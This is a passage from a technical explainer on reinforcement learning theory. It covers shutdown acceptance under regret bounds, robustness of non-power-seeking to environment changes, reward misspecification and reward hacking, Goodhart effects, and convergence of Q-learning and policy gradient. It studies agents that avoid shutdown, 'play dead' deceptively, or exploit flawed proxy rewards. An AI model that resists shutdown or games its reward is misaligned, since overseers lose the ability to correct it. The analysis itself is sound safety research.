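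Suppose an agent chooses between shutdown and $n$ other outcomes, each with an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. By symmetry, shutdown is the best choice with probability $1/(n+1)$. Now ask how often shutdown is within some margin $e$ of the best. If its reward is $x$, the other $n$ rewards must all fall below $x+e$, which has probability $(x+e)^n$, or is certain once $x$ exceeds $1-e$. Averaging over $x$ gives

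$$\int_0^{1-e}(x+e)^n\,dx+e\;=\;e+\frac{1-e^{\,n+1}}{n+1}$$

For two alternatives to shutdown and a margin of $e = 0.1$, shutdown is optimal 33% of the time and near-optimal 43% of the time. For a hundred alternatives, the figures are 1% and 11%. As the number of alternatives grows, the first figure approaches zero, but the second never falls below $e$.

In this example the tendency weakens gradually. With a hundred alternatives, an agent whose regret is always below 0.1 must avoid shutdown in 89% of cases. In the other 11%, the bound permits either choice. An agent that picked at random among all the acceptable outcomes would shut down in only about 1% of cases, by the same symmetry that applies to the satisficer. This is because when shutdown is acceptable, roughly ten other outcomes usually are too. An agent with a bias towards shutdown could choose it in all 11%. A regret bound doesn't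 distinguish between these agents. Retargetability does, but a trained network may well have biases of its own.

All this assumes that the bound applies to the shutdown choice. Suppose we know only that average regret over all situations is at most 0.01, and that the shutdown choice arises in 0.1% of them. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent can lose at most 1 in that choice. Choosing as badly as possible every time would add at most 0.001 to the average, a tenth of what the bound allows, so the agent could do anything about shutdown and still meet the bound. To guarantee an expected regret below 0.1 in the shutdown choice, the average would have to be below 0.0001. Training scores are usually averages, so a very good score is compatible with almost any behaviour in rare situations.

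### Whether acceptance of shutdown survives small changes

The theorems so far concern what most reward functions favour. In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask whether an agent that accepts shutdown in one environment would still accept it in a slightly different one. This matters because developers test a system in one setting and deploy it in another.

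They model shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent can't leave once it enters. Their first result uses the demanding kind of near-optimality, with regret below $\varepsilon$ in *every* state. An environment is $(N,\varepsilon)$-safe if every such policy reaches a safe state within $N$ steps on average. The result must therefore start from a task whose reward makes shutting down worthwhile, for example because later rewards are heavily discounted.

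To compare two environments, Gunter and colleagues first define a distance between a state $s$ in one and a state $s'$ in the other:

$$d(s,s')=\max_a\Big\{c_R\,\big|R(s,a)-R'(s',a)\big|+c_T\,W_d\big(P(s,a),P'(s',a)\big)\Big\}$$

The first term measures the difference in immediate reward for an action $a$. The second measures the difference between the next-state probabilities $P$ and $P'$. $W_d$ is the smallest total distance that probability must move between states to turn one set of probabilities into the other, with each distance $d$ weighted by the amount of probability moved. Because $d$ appears in its own definition, two states count as close only if everything that can follow from them is also close. The weights $c_R$ and $c_T$ add up to 1. The distance between two environments is the largest distance from any state in either environment to the nearest state in the other.

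If an environment is $(N,\varepsilon)$-safe, then for some small distance $\delta$, any environment within $\delta$ of it is $(N+1,\varepsilon/2)$-safe, provided that no unsafe state in the new environment lies within $\sqrt{\delta}$ of a safe one (Theorem 5.7). The agent may take about one step longer to shut down in the new environment, and the guarantee covers only policies that are closer to optimal than the original guarantee required.

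The proviso about unsafe states excludes what Gunter and colleagues call playing dead. An example is a standby mode that gives almost no reward and looks just like Off, except that the controller has a tiny chance of waking the machine at each step. Standby and Off are nearly identical under the distance above, but the theorem fails if an environment contains such a state, however small the change that introduces it. Gunter and colleagues describe the resulting behaviour as deceptive. In their proof's construction, however, every route to Off now leads to standby instead, so no policy can reach real shutdown. The example is therefore as much about a faulty off switch as about a deceptive agent.

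They acknowledge other limits. The permitted change $\delta$ may be too small to cover any realistic difference between testing and deployment. An agent may resist shutdown for a while before accepting it. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown to every step makes any environment "safe" with $N$ equal to a million, but this guarantee offers little reassurance. The worst-case time to compute the distance grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of states, so ten times as many states take about 100,000 times as long. They also think it extremely unlikely that anyone will ever build near-optimal agents for real-world goals, though such agents may be achievable in settings like chess.

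The second result doesn't assume optimality and considers one fixed policy, such as a particular language model. The states are now the model's embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the text so far), together with facts about the world that the model can't observe. The actions are tokens. Safety is the probability that the model eventually shuts down, which developers could estimate by running it many times.

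For a fixed policy, a sufficiently small change to the environment can't cause a sudden drop in this probability. Theorem 6.5 limits the drop, per unit of change, to

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\left(1+\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\right)\left|S_{\text{safe}}\right|$$

Here $|S_{\text{safe}}|$ is the number of safe states, and $\lambda$ measures how slowly the system moves towards shutdown (values near 1 mean very slowly). With one safe state and $\lambda = 0.9$, the limit is 110, so a change of size 0.0001 could lower the probability of shutdown by at most 1.1 percentage points. With $\lambda = 0.99$, the limit is 10,100, and the same change could in principle remove the guarantee entirely.

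The theorem is useful only for very small changes, because of how it measures them. It adds up the movements of all the embeddings, then multiplies the sum by half the number of states and by a bound on how sharply the policy responds to its input. If that bound is 1 and there are a thousand states, each with an embedding that moves by 0.001, the total is 500. The theorem isn't useful at that size, even though each input has barely moved.

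Greater capability can make this worse. A more capable model is better at telling a test from real use, so its embeddings of the two will move further apart. Developers can at least measure that distance directly.

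## Other theorems that allow for imperfect agents, and how large their errors grow

Gunter and colleagues' guarantee quickly stops holding because it adds up small errors across all the states. Some other theorems about imperfect agents tolerate more error, and some tolerate much less. The difference depends mainly on where the errors may occur and whether optimization steers the agent towards them.

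### Acting on slightly wrong values

Many agents estimate the value of each state and then act greedily, picking the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted estimated value. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, tightened an earlier limit on what such an agent can lose. If its estimates are wrong by at most $e$ in every state, then from any starting point its regret is at most

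$$\frac{2\gamma e}{1-\gamma}$$

To prove this, let $L$ be the greedy policy's loss in the state where it loses most. The agent prefers a worse action to the optimal one only if it overestimates the value of what follows the worse action or underestimates the value of what follows the optimal one. Each error is at most $e$ and is discounted by $\gamma$ because it lies one step ahead, so this choice loses at most $2\gamma e$. From the next state onwards, the policy again loses at most $L$, discounted by $\gamma$. Therefore $L \le 2\gamma e + \gamma L$, which rearranges to the bound.

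With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $e = 0.01$, the bound is 1.98. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns can reach 100, so the agent loses at most about 2% of the maximum return. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the same error allows a loss of about 20, because the agent can repeat its mistake across ten times as many steps. Returns can also reach 1,000, so the loss is still at most about 2% of the maximum.

The bound describes the worst case, and the actual loss is often far smaller. After four sweeps of value iteration on the sorting machine, the estimates for Ready and Working are both too low by about 4.5. The greedy policy is already optimal, so its actual loss is zero, but the bound on its loss is 82, even though the best possible return is 10.

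The theorem's condition is hard to meet because it must hold "in every state". Suppose a network correctly values 9,999 states at 50 each, but gives a value of 100 to one dead end that is worth nothing. Its average error is only 0.01, but if the agent can step into the dead end from anywhere, the greedy policy goes there and earns nothing. A greedy policy chooses states with the highest estimates, so it tends to choose ones the network overrates.

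Nobody can calculate $e$ without already knowing the optimal values, but Singh and Yee describe how to bound it by running one more sweep of value iteration and noting the largest change in any state's value. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $e$ is at most 100 times that change, so guaranteeing a loss below 1.98 requires a sweep that changes no value by more than 0.0001. A program can check every state in a table of values, but not every possible chess position.

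Singh and Yee add that an agent can lose very little return and still be far from succeeding. If an agent's only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 20 steps away, and $\gamma$ is 0.5, then never reaching the goal lowers its return by about 0.000001.

### Agents that must contain a model of their world

Singh and Yee derive a limit on an agent's loss from the errors in what it knows. Two theorems from Google DeepMind instead start from a limit on the loss and show what the agent must know.

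Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a single decision that doesn't affect its environment, such as a diagnosis or a forecast. They describe the environment with a causal model, a network with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each effect given its causes. The agent must cope with many changes to this environment, such as someone fixing a variable at some value, or doing so at random with a known probability. It knows which change has happened.

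Suppose 20% of a factory's parts are faulty, and the agent earns 1 for correctly guessing whether a part is faulty. An observer who doesn't know the 20% figure asks what the agent would guess if someone picked a fraction $q$ of all parts at random and broke them. An optimal agent switches its guess from "sound" to "faulty" when half the parts are faulty, which happens at $q = 0.375$, since $0.375 + 0.625 \times 0.2 = 0.5$. The observer can calculate the original 20% from this switching point.

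If the agent may have a regret of up to 0.1, either guess is acceptable while the faulty share is between 45% and 55%. The agent may switch guesses anywhere in that range, so the observer's estimate could be between 11% and 27%. With a regret of at most 0.01, the estimate would be between about 19% and 21%.

Richens and Everitt prove this pattern for almost all decision problems of the kind they study. Optimal decisions after every such change determine the exact causal model of everything that affects the outcome. When regret is small but not zero, errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and the recovered model may omit weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that a causal model with small errors is enough to find decisions with proportionally small regret.

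*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to agents that act over many steps. The environment is an MDP without rewards, in which the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. The agent is given goals, such as reaching one state, taking a certain action there and then reaching another. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest chain. An agent has a failure rate of $\delta$ up to depth $n$ if, for every goal of depth at most $n$, it succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible policy.

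Let $P$ be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. An observer who knows only how the agent responds to goals can compute an estimate $\hat P$ that satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The sorting machine doesn't meet the theorem's conditions because it can never leave Off. This also rules out any other environment with permanent shutdown. But suppose someone restarts the machine after each jam, and the observer wants to know how often fast sorting causes one. The observer offers the agent a choice. It can switch on a green light and then have at most $k$ jams in 100 fast sorts, or switch on a blue light and then have more than $k$. The light it picks shows which outcome it treats as more likely.

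As the observer raises $k$ from zero, a perfect agent first picks green at $k = 50$, which gives the correct estimate of one half. An agent with a failure rate of 0.2 must first pick green at 49, 50 or 51, and even one with a failure rate of 0.9 must do so between 43 and 57. The general formula gives looser bounds on the error, 0.056 for a failure rate of 0.2 and 0.16 for 0.9, but it covers all environments of this kind. Making the goals about four times as deep halves the bound, so an agent that fails often but can still handle very deep goals must have an accurate model.

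Rare events are an exception. If an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an accident, the formula with the same depth and a failure rate of 0.2 allows an error of 0.0035, more than three times the probability itself. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions even if its behaviour contained no information about that accident.

Richens and colleagues prove that if all of an agent's goals concern only the next step, even perfect behaviour gives no bounds on the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. It would choose the same action whether its two options worked 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10% of the time.

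The 2025 theorem also assumes that the agent never randomizes, which excludes a network that samples its actions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption for failure rates below one half. At one half, an agent could choose the light by tossing a coin, so its choices would reveal nothing. For the jam example, Cifuentes's bound on the error is about 0.09 at a failure rate of 0.2 and 0.18 at 0.49.

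Cifuentes also covers agents that can't see the whole state. This is surprising because such an agent may not be able to tell whether it has met its goal. The proof works because the goals have no deadline, so after its first choice the agent can act at random and still do as well as possible. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold with a penalty for delay.

All these theorems require low regret or a low failure rate on every question in a certain set, and we can't assume that a trained network meets this condition. Richens and colleagues therefore tested agents that met it only on average, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals. Even so, the average error of the recovered model fell from 0.157 to 0.034 for queries with a depth setting of 50 as the training data grew from 500 to 10,000 steps. This is encouraging but not surprising,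 because the agents planned with an explicit model learned from the data. The experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on a network trained without an explicit model.

The theorems show that a capable agent's behaviour contains information about its world. They don't show that the agent uses this information to plan, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, or which goals it would pursue if nobody gave it any.

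### Rewards that are slightly wrong

In the results above, the agent has the correct task but imperfect knowledge or skill. Designers also make errors in the reward, which is often a proxy for what they want.

The agent's loss is small if the error is small for every state and action. Singh and Yee show that when the agent's reward figures are also wrong by at most $\alpha$ for every state and action, the bound on its loss rises by $2\alpha/(1-\gamma)$. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 2 points out of a possible 100. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes earlier work on robust decision-making that also assumes the proxy is within a fixed distance of the true reward for every state and action.

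Developers who learn a reward function from data usually know only its average error on similar data. Suppose the sorting machine also has a test mode, which keeps it running without sorting or earning anything. One in a thousand recorded steps uses this mode, and the reward model wrongly gives each of those steps 5 points. If the model makes no other errors, its average error is 0.005. A policy that maximizes the learned reward runs the test mode forever. Its predicted return is 50 and its true return is 0, while sorting slowly would have earned 10.

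An average error below 0.001 would have prevented this, because the learned reward for the test mode would then have been less than the 1 point for sorting slowly. If the test mode had never appeared in the data, no average error would have been low enough. Fluri, Lang and colleagues prove general results of this kind in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). For a fixed data distribution that covers every state and action, a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret. But for any average error, however small, some data distributions allow a reward model with that error to lead to high regret.

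Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, examine when a proxy is safe however hard an agent optimizes it. They call a proxy unhackable if it never ranks one policy above another when the true reward ranks them the opposite way. If agents may randomize, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, except in the trivial case where one of the two rewards ranks all policies equally.

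Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that leaves out the kitchen is safe if the robot always or never cleans each room, but not if it can clean a room some of the time. A policy of cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and has a true value of 1. A policy of always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the attic nine times in ten, scores only 0.9 on the proxy but has a true value of 1.9. The definition counts any such disagreement, however harmless, and *Correlated Proxies* calls it too restrictive. A designer can use the definition to find out that a guarantee is missing, but not to estimate how much harm to expect.

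### When more optimization makes things worse

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens while an agent is optimizing a proxy. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

A hypothetical machine divides its time between idling, quick checks and careful checks. These activities are truly worth 0, 1 and 2 points per unit of time, but the proxy gives them 0, 2 and 1.

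| Stage | Idle | Quick | Careful | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| No idling left | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Proxy optimum | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The fastest way to raise the proxy at first is to replace idling with quick checks, which also raises the true score. Once no idle time is left, the only way to raise the proxy further is to replace careful checks with quick ones, and the true score falls back to where it began.

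Karwowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. They represent each policy by its visit distribution, this time counting each action in each state separately. In a finite MDP, these distributions form a shape with flat faces, whose corners are policies that don't randomize. For the machine above, the shape is a triangle. Each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and optimizing it means moving as far as possible in that direction.

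If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction from inside the solid raises both returns. In the example the angle is 60 degrees. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and continue along that face. The new direction still raises the proxy return, but it may be more than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction, as in the example, where the angle becomes 120 degrees, and then the true return falls. A longer path makes more turns, and after any of them the true return may start to fall.

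To measure how often the true return falls, they generated grids, trees and random MDPs, drew pairs of random reward functions, and blended each pair to make proxies at varying distances from the true reward. They then optimized each proxy with increasing pressure, using a version of value iteration rather than a neural network. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return rose and then fell. That figure includes drops of any size and depends on the mixture of environments and rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often real training goes wrong.

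An agent can avoid the fall by stopping early, if its designers know the largest possible angle $\theta$ between the proxy and the true reward. It stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below $\sin\theta$ times the rate of gain in the proxy's own direction. In the example, the rate halves at the edge of the triangle, which takes it below the threshold ($\sin 60°$ is about 0.87), so the agent stops there with a true score of 1.33. This rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it also lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops the agent whenever any true reward within the angle could fall, even though most of them would have kept rising.

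### Treating means as ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a three-state example in which a small mistake in the reward produces the worst possible behaviour. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. If it tries to leave, it has a small chance at each step of reaching an intermediate state with a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move to a goal state, which has a large reward and always sends it back to the common state.

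Let the chance of leaving be 1% and the goal reward be 100. A round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best the agent can do. Suppose the proxy gives the intermediate state a reward of 1 instead of −1, perhaps because the designer knows that it leads to the goal. Staying there earns a proxy reward of 1 per step, while a round trip earns 101 in 102 steps, or about 0.99 per step. The agent that maximizes the proxy therefore stays in the intermediate state forever and earns a true average of −1 per step, the lowest possible.

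This is consistent with the rule that small errors everywhere do limited damage. An error of at most 2 in every state limits the loss to 4 per step, and the actual loss is 1.97. But every achievable average lies between −1 and 0.97, so a limit of 4 doesn't exclude any of them. The agent can collect the reward of 100 only about once in 102 steps, so an error of 2 is larger than it seems next to that reward.

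Marklund and colleagues define the mistake as blending a state's reward with its value, which is the future reward expected from it. They prove that for any fixed degree of blending, however slight, a large enough goal reward and a small enough chance of leaving produce the worst average. With the numbers above, a blend containing just over 2% of the value is enough.

Learning from human choices can introduce this mistake. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike the taste of vegetables but want to be healthy. A standard method fits a reward function to people's choices between short clips of behaviour, assuming that people judge each clip by the reward within it. Suppose people also consider the value of the state in which each clip leaves the agent, and know those values correctly. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons of single steps, the method then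 learns each state's value plus a constant, instead of its reward. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two.

The theorem about the worst average covers only the three-state example. The authors expect similar trouble where an agent can't often revisit high-reward states but can linger in unrewarding states that lead to them.

### What makes a result robust or fragile

| Result | What is small | Where | Effect |
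|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and Yee | Error in values | Every state | Loss limited in proportion |
| Richens and Everitt | Regret | After every change considered | Model error in proportion |
| Richens and colleagues | Failure rate | Every goal used | Model improves with depth |
| Fluri and colleagues | Error in learned reward | On average over the data | Regret can still be high |
| Karwowski and colleagues | Angle between rewards | Across all policies | True return may rise, then fall |
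| Marklund and colleagues | Share of value in the reward | Every state | Worst average, in some tasks |

A conclusion degrades gradually only if the guarantee behind it holds everywhere, and a training score doesn't provide such a guarantee. The permitted loss must also be small compared with the returns the agent can achieve, which it isn't in the three-state example.

The direction of the error matters too. Random errors in an estimate may do little harm if the agent doesn't seek them out, but an agent that maximizes the estimate tends to choose options whose value is overestimated. When the proxy is flawed, a suboptimal policy can therefore serve the designer better than the optimal one, so a proof about the optimal policy may predict harm that a less thoroughly trained agent would not cause.

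## When reinforcement learning provably finds the optimal policy

For small problems, some training methods provably reach an optimal policy even though the learner starts with no knowledge of its environment. These proofs are the best theoretical support for the claim that training produces near-optimal agents, and their conditions show how much of that support extends to neural networks.

### Q-learning

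The action value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Acting greedily on these values is optimal. Q-learning estimates them from experience, using a table with one entry for each state-action pair. When action $a$ in state $s$ gives reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the program changes a single entry:

$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{b}Q(s',b)\right]$$

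The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves towards the target in brackets. Unlike value iteration, this rule doesn't use the transition probabilities.

For the sorting machine in Working, the correct values are 10 for sorting slowly and 7.5 for sorting fast once and then acting optimally. Suppose every entry starts at 0 and $\alpha$ is 1/2.

| Action | Result | Target | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|
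| Sort fast | earns 3, keeps working | 3 + 0.9 × 0 = 3 | fast: 1.5 |
| Sort slowly | earns 1, keeps working | 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35 | slow: 1.175 |
| Sort fast | earns 3, jams | 3 + 0.9 × 0 = 3 | fast: 2.25 |

The table now gives the wrong action the higher value. A greedy learner would never sort slowly again, because every target for sorting fast is at least 3 and its entry can't fall back to 1.175. The learner's regret would stay at about 4.5.

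Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to the correct values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded and the step sizes for each state-action pair satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\alpha_i=\infty,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\alpha_i^2<\infty$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the step size the program uses the $i$-th time it tries that pair. As Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, point out, the first sum can be infinite only if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan add that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under weaker conditions when outcomes are random.

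The steps 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet both conditions. The first condition lets an entry recover from any starting value, and the second makes the effect of luck shrink toward zero. With a constant step of 1/2, two fast sorts without a jam would raise a correct entry of 7.5 to 9.75 and then 10.9, above the value of sorting slowly, and such errors would recur however long training went on.

The theorem requires endless tries, and one run of the machine can't supply them because a jam is permanent. Restarting the machine solves this, since the theorem allows the learner to begin again from any state. But if an action does damage that nobody can undo, the learner can't meet the requirement.

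### Why the errors shrink

The proof depends on the Bellman operator $T$, which replaces every entry with its average target:

$$(TQ)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\max_b Q(s',b)$$

Each sweep of value iteration applies $T$ once, which multiplies the largest error in the table by at most $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and no entry is wrong by more than 10, the highest entry in each next state is also wrong by at most 10. Averaging over next states can't increase that error, and discounting reduces it to at most 9. $T$ is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the largest difference between any two tables by at most $\gamma$, so the correct table is the only one it leaves unchanged.

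Q-learning uses the one next state that occurs instead of computing this average. Because the environment produces next states with the right probabilities, the target is still correct on average. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, therefore treat Q-learning as value iteration with random noise, and prove that the contraction makes its estimates converge despite the noise if the step sizes shrink as above.

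Watkins and Dayan's original proof instead builds an artificial game from the agent's experiences. Each experience is a card in a stack, with the newest on top. To take an action, a player goes down the stack looking for cards with the current state and action, accepting each with a probability equal to its step size, until accepting one. That card gives the reward and the next state, and play continues with the cards below it. The Q-table always contains the exact optimal action values for this game. As the stack grows, the game's probabilities approach those of the real environment.

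### How long convergence can take

A step-size schedule can satisfy the theorem's conditions and still make learning too slow to be useful. Suppose sorting slowly were the machine's only action, and the program used a step of $1/n$ on the $n$-th try. Each update would multiply the error by $1-(1-\gamma)/n$, so the error would shrink roughly as $n^{-(1-\gamma)}$. With $\gamma=0.9$, halving the error would require multiplying the total number of tries by about a thousand. With $\gamma=0.99$, it would require multiplying it by $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

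Better schedules exist. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, consider a simulator that supplies one sample for every state-action pair in each round. With steps that shrink as $1/(1+(1-\gamma)n)$, the number of samples needed to bring every entry within $\varepsilon$ of its correct value is, apart from logarithmic factors, of the order of

$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$$

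where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 still makes learning 10,000 times as expensive. For language, the factor $|S|$ is worse still: a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ texts of 20 tokens.

### Policy gradient with a table

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. In the tabular softmax version, each state-action pair has its own parameter $\theta_{s,a}$, and the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\theta_{s,a}}$. The gradient is then

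$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta_{s,a}}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;d(s)\;\pi(a\mid s)\;A(s,a)$$

Here $d(s)$ is the discounted share of time the policy spends in state $s$. The advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much better action $a$ is than the policy's average behaviour in $s$.

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* that gradient ascent converges to an optimal policy if the gradients are exact, the steps are small enough and training episodes can start in any state. The standard guarantee that gradient ascent reaches the maximum of a concave function doesn't apply, because the return isn't a concave function of the parameters. Even with one state and two actions, it is an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

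The formula explains most of this result. The gradient is zero only if, for every state and action, one of the formula's three factors is zero. Because training can start in any state, $d(s)$ is always positive, and the softmax keeps every action's probability positive. A policy with finite parameters and zero gradient must therefore have zero advantage for every action in every state, so no action would improve on it.

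The remaining danger is that the parameters grow without limit while the policy settles on a bad action. The better action's probability would then approach zero, and so would its gradient. Agarwal and colleagues rule this out by contradiction. The better action keeps a positive advantage, so its parameter keeps rising, and they show that this is inconsistent with its probability vanishing.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) added a convergence rate in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. For one state and rewards between 0 and 1, regret after $t$ updates is at most $5/(c^2t)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best action has during training. With three actions that start out equally likely, $c$ is 1/3, and regret is at most 0.01 after 4,500 updates. If $c$ is 0.001, the bound guarantees the same regret only after 500 million updates.

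### Why rare actions are learned slowly

Consider one state with two actions. The better one has probability $p$ and pays $D$ more than the other. The policy's average reward is $(1-p)D$ below the better action's and $pD$ above the worse one's, so the gradient raises the first parameter at the rate $p(1-p)D$ and lowers the second at the same rate. The gap between the parameters therefore grows at $2Dp(1-p)$. Since $p$ changes by $p(1-p)$ for each unit of that gap,

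$$\frac{dp}{dt}=2D\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Time $t$ is the number of updates multiplied by a small learning rate. At $p=0.5$ the rate is $0.125D$, and at $p=0.01$ it is about $0.0002D$, roughly 640 times slower. This slowness has nothing to do with a lack of data, because the calculation uses exact gradients. Integrating the formula gives the time that the better action needs to reach a probability of one half:

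| Starting probability | Policy gradient | Natural policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6/D | 2.2/D |
| 0.01 | 54/D | 4.6/D |
| 0.001 | 506/D | 6.9/D |
| 0.000001 | about 500,000/D | 13.8/D |

The last column is for natural policy gradient, which rescales the update to cancel the factor $\pi(a\mid s)$. For tabular policies, Agarwal and colleagues prove that it needs at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ updates to bring regret below $\varepsilon$, regardless of the number of states. This again assumes exact advantages, and a learner that has rarely tried an action has little basis for estimating that action's advantage.

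A third action can make matters worse. Mei and colleagues consider rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, with starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. At first the second-best action's parameter rises over four times as fast as the best action's, because the policy takes it more often. The policy moves towards the second-best action and then has to move away from it, with only a small difference in reward to drive the change.

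With many states, these delays can compound. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct an MDP with at most three actions per state in which softmax policy gradient with learning rate $\eta$ needs at least

$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|S|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

updates to bring average regret down to 0.07, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. Gradients are exact, all actions start out equally likely, and episodes start in every state equally often. The important states form a chain. Until the policy has learned what to do further along, the right action in a given state looks worse than its alternatives, so training makes it rarer. When it finally looks better, it is so rare that recovery is extremely slow. Ignoring constant factors, a state's learning time is at least that of the state two places earlier in the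 learning order, raised to the power 1.5. If one state took 1,000 updates, the next ones in this sequence would take about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

Li and colleagues designed this MDP to be hard, so their result doesn't imply that ordinary tasks take this long. But the same effect also appears in language models. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on prompts with two formatting requirements. When the model already met one requirement much more often than the other, giving half a point for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only answers that met both could teach it both.

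Shang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model with a single prompt, that changing the rewards of sufficiently improbable answers hardly affects the policy over any fixed period of training. If an answer that the model almost never gives had the highest reward, the optimal policy would always give it, but training could produce almost the same policy as it would without that reward.

### From tables to networks

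Training a neural network violates several of these conditions. Any real training run ends, so its step sizes have a finite sum, and it can't visit most states even once. The theorems also assume a fixed MDP, but the rewards may change during training, for example if developers update the model that scores the answers. The states the policy visits change as the policy changes, and training on new states can undo what the network learned from old ones.

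That last problem arises because states share parameters. In a table, updating one entry doesn't change the others. Watkins and Dayan assume a table for this reason, and note that Q-learning may not converge correctly with other representations.

Although the Bellman operator is a contraction, fitting a model to its targets can increase the largest error. Suppose a model with a single weight $w$ values one state at $w$ and a second at $2w$. The first state leads to the second, the second ends the episode, and all rewards are zero, so both true values are zero. With $w=1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, the largest error is 2. The Bellman operator gives targets of 1.8 and 0, which reduces the largest error to 1.8. But if the program fits only the first state, it sets $w$ to 1.8, which raises the second estimate, and therefore the largest error, to 3.6.

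### Baird's counterexample and the deadly triad

*Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) gives a famous example of this failure. A common version has six upper states and one lower state. The model estimates the value of upper state $i$ as $2w_i+w_8$ and the value of the lower state as $w_7+2w_8$. All rewards are zero, so setting every weight to zero would give exactly the right values. The task is to evaluate a policy that always moves to the lower state, using data from another policy that visits all seven states equally often.

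Let $\gamma$ be 0.99, $w_7$ be 10 and the other weights be 1. The upper states then have estimates of 3 and the lower state has an estimate of 12, so the target for every state is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. The six upper estimates are far below this target, so correcting them raises the shared weight $w_8$. The lower estimate is slightly above the target, so correcting it lowers $w_8$ a little. After one sweep through all seven states with a step size of 0.01, the upper estimates are about 3.89 and the lower one is about 13.06.

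Every estimate has moved away from zero, and the increase in the lower estimate raises the next target. The estimates eventually grow by about 1.7% per sweep, without limit. More data would not help, because the calculation already uses exact average updates, and a smaller step size would only slow the growth.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, call the combination behind this failure the deadly triad: function approximation, bootstrapping (using one estimate as the target for another) and off-policy learning (learning about one policy from data that another generated). According to the lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation*, any two are safe, but all three together may be unstable.

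Removing function approximation, bootstrapping or off-policy data is enough to stop the estimates in Baird's example from diverging. If each state has its own table entry, raising the upper states' estimates no longer raises the lower state's. Without bootstrapping, the targets are the actual returns, which are all zero. If the data come from the policy under evaluation, the learner spends almost all its time in the lower state, where every update reduces the estimate.

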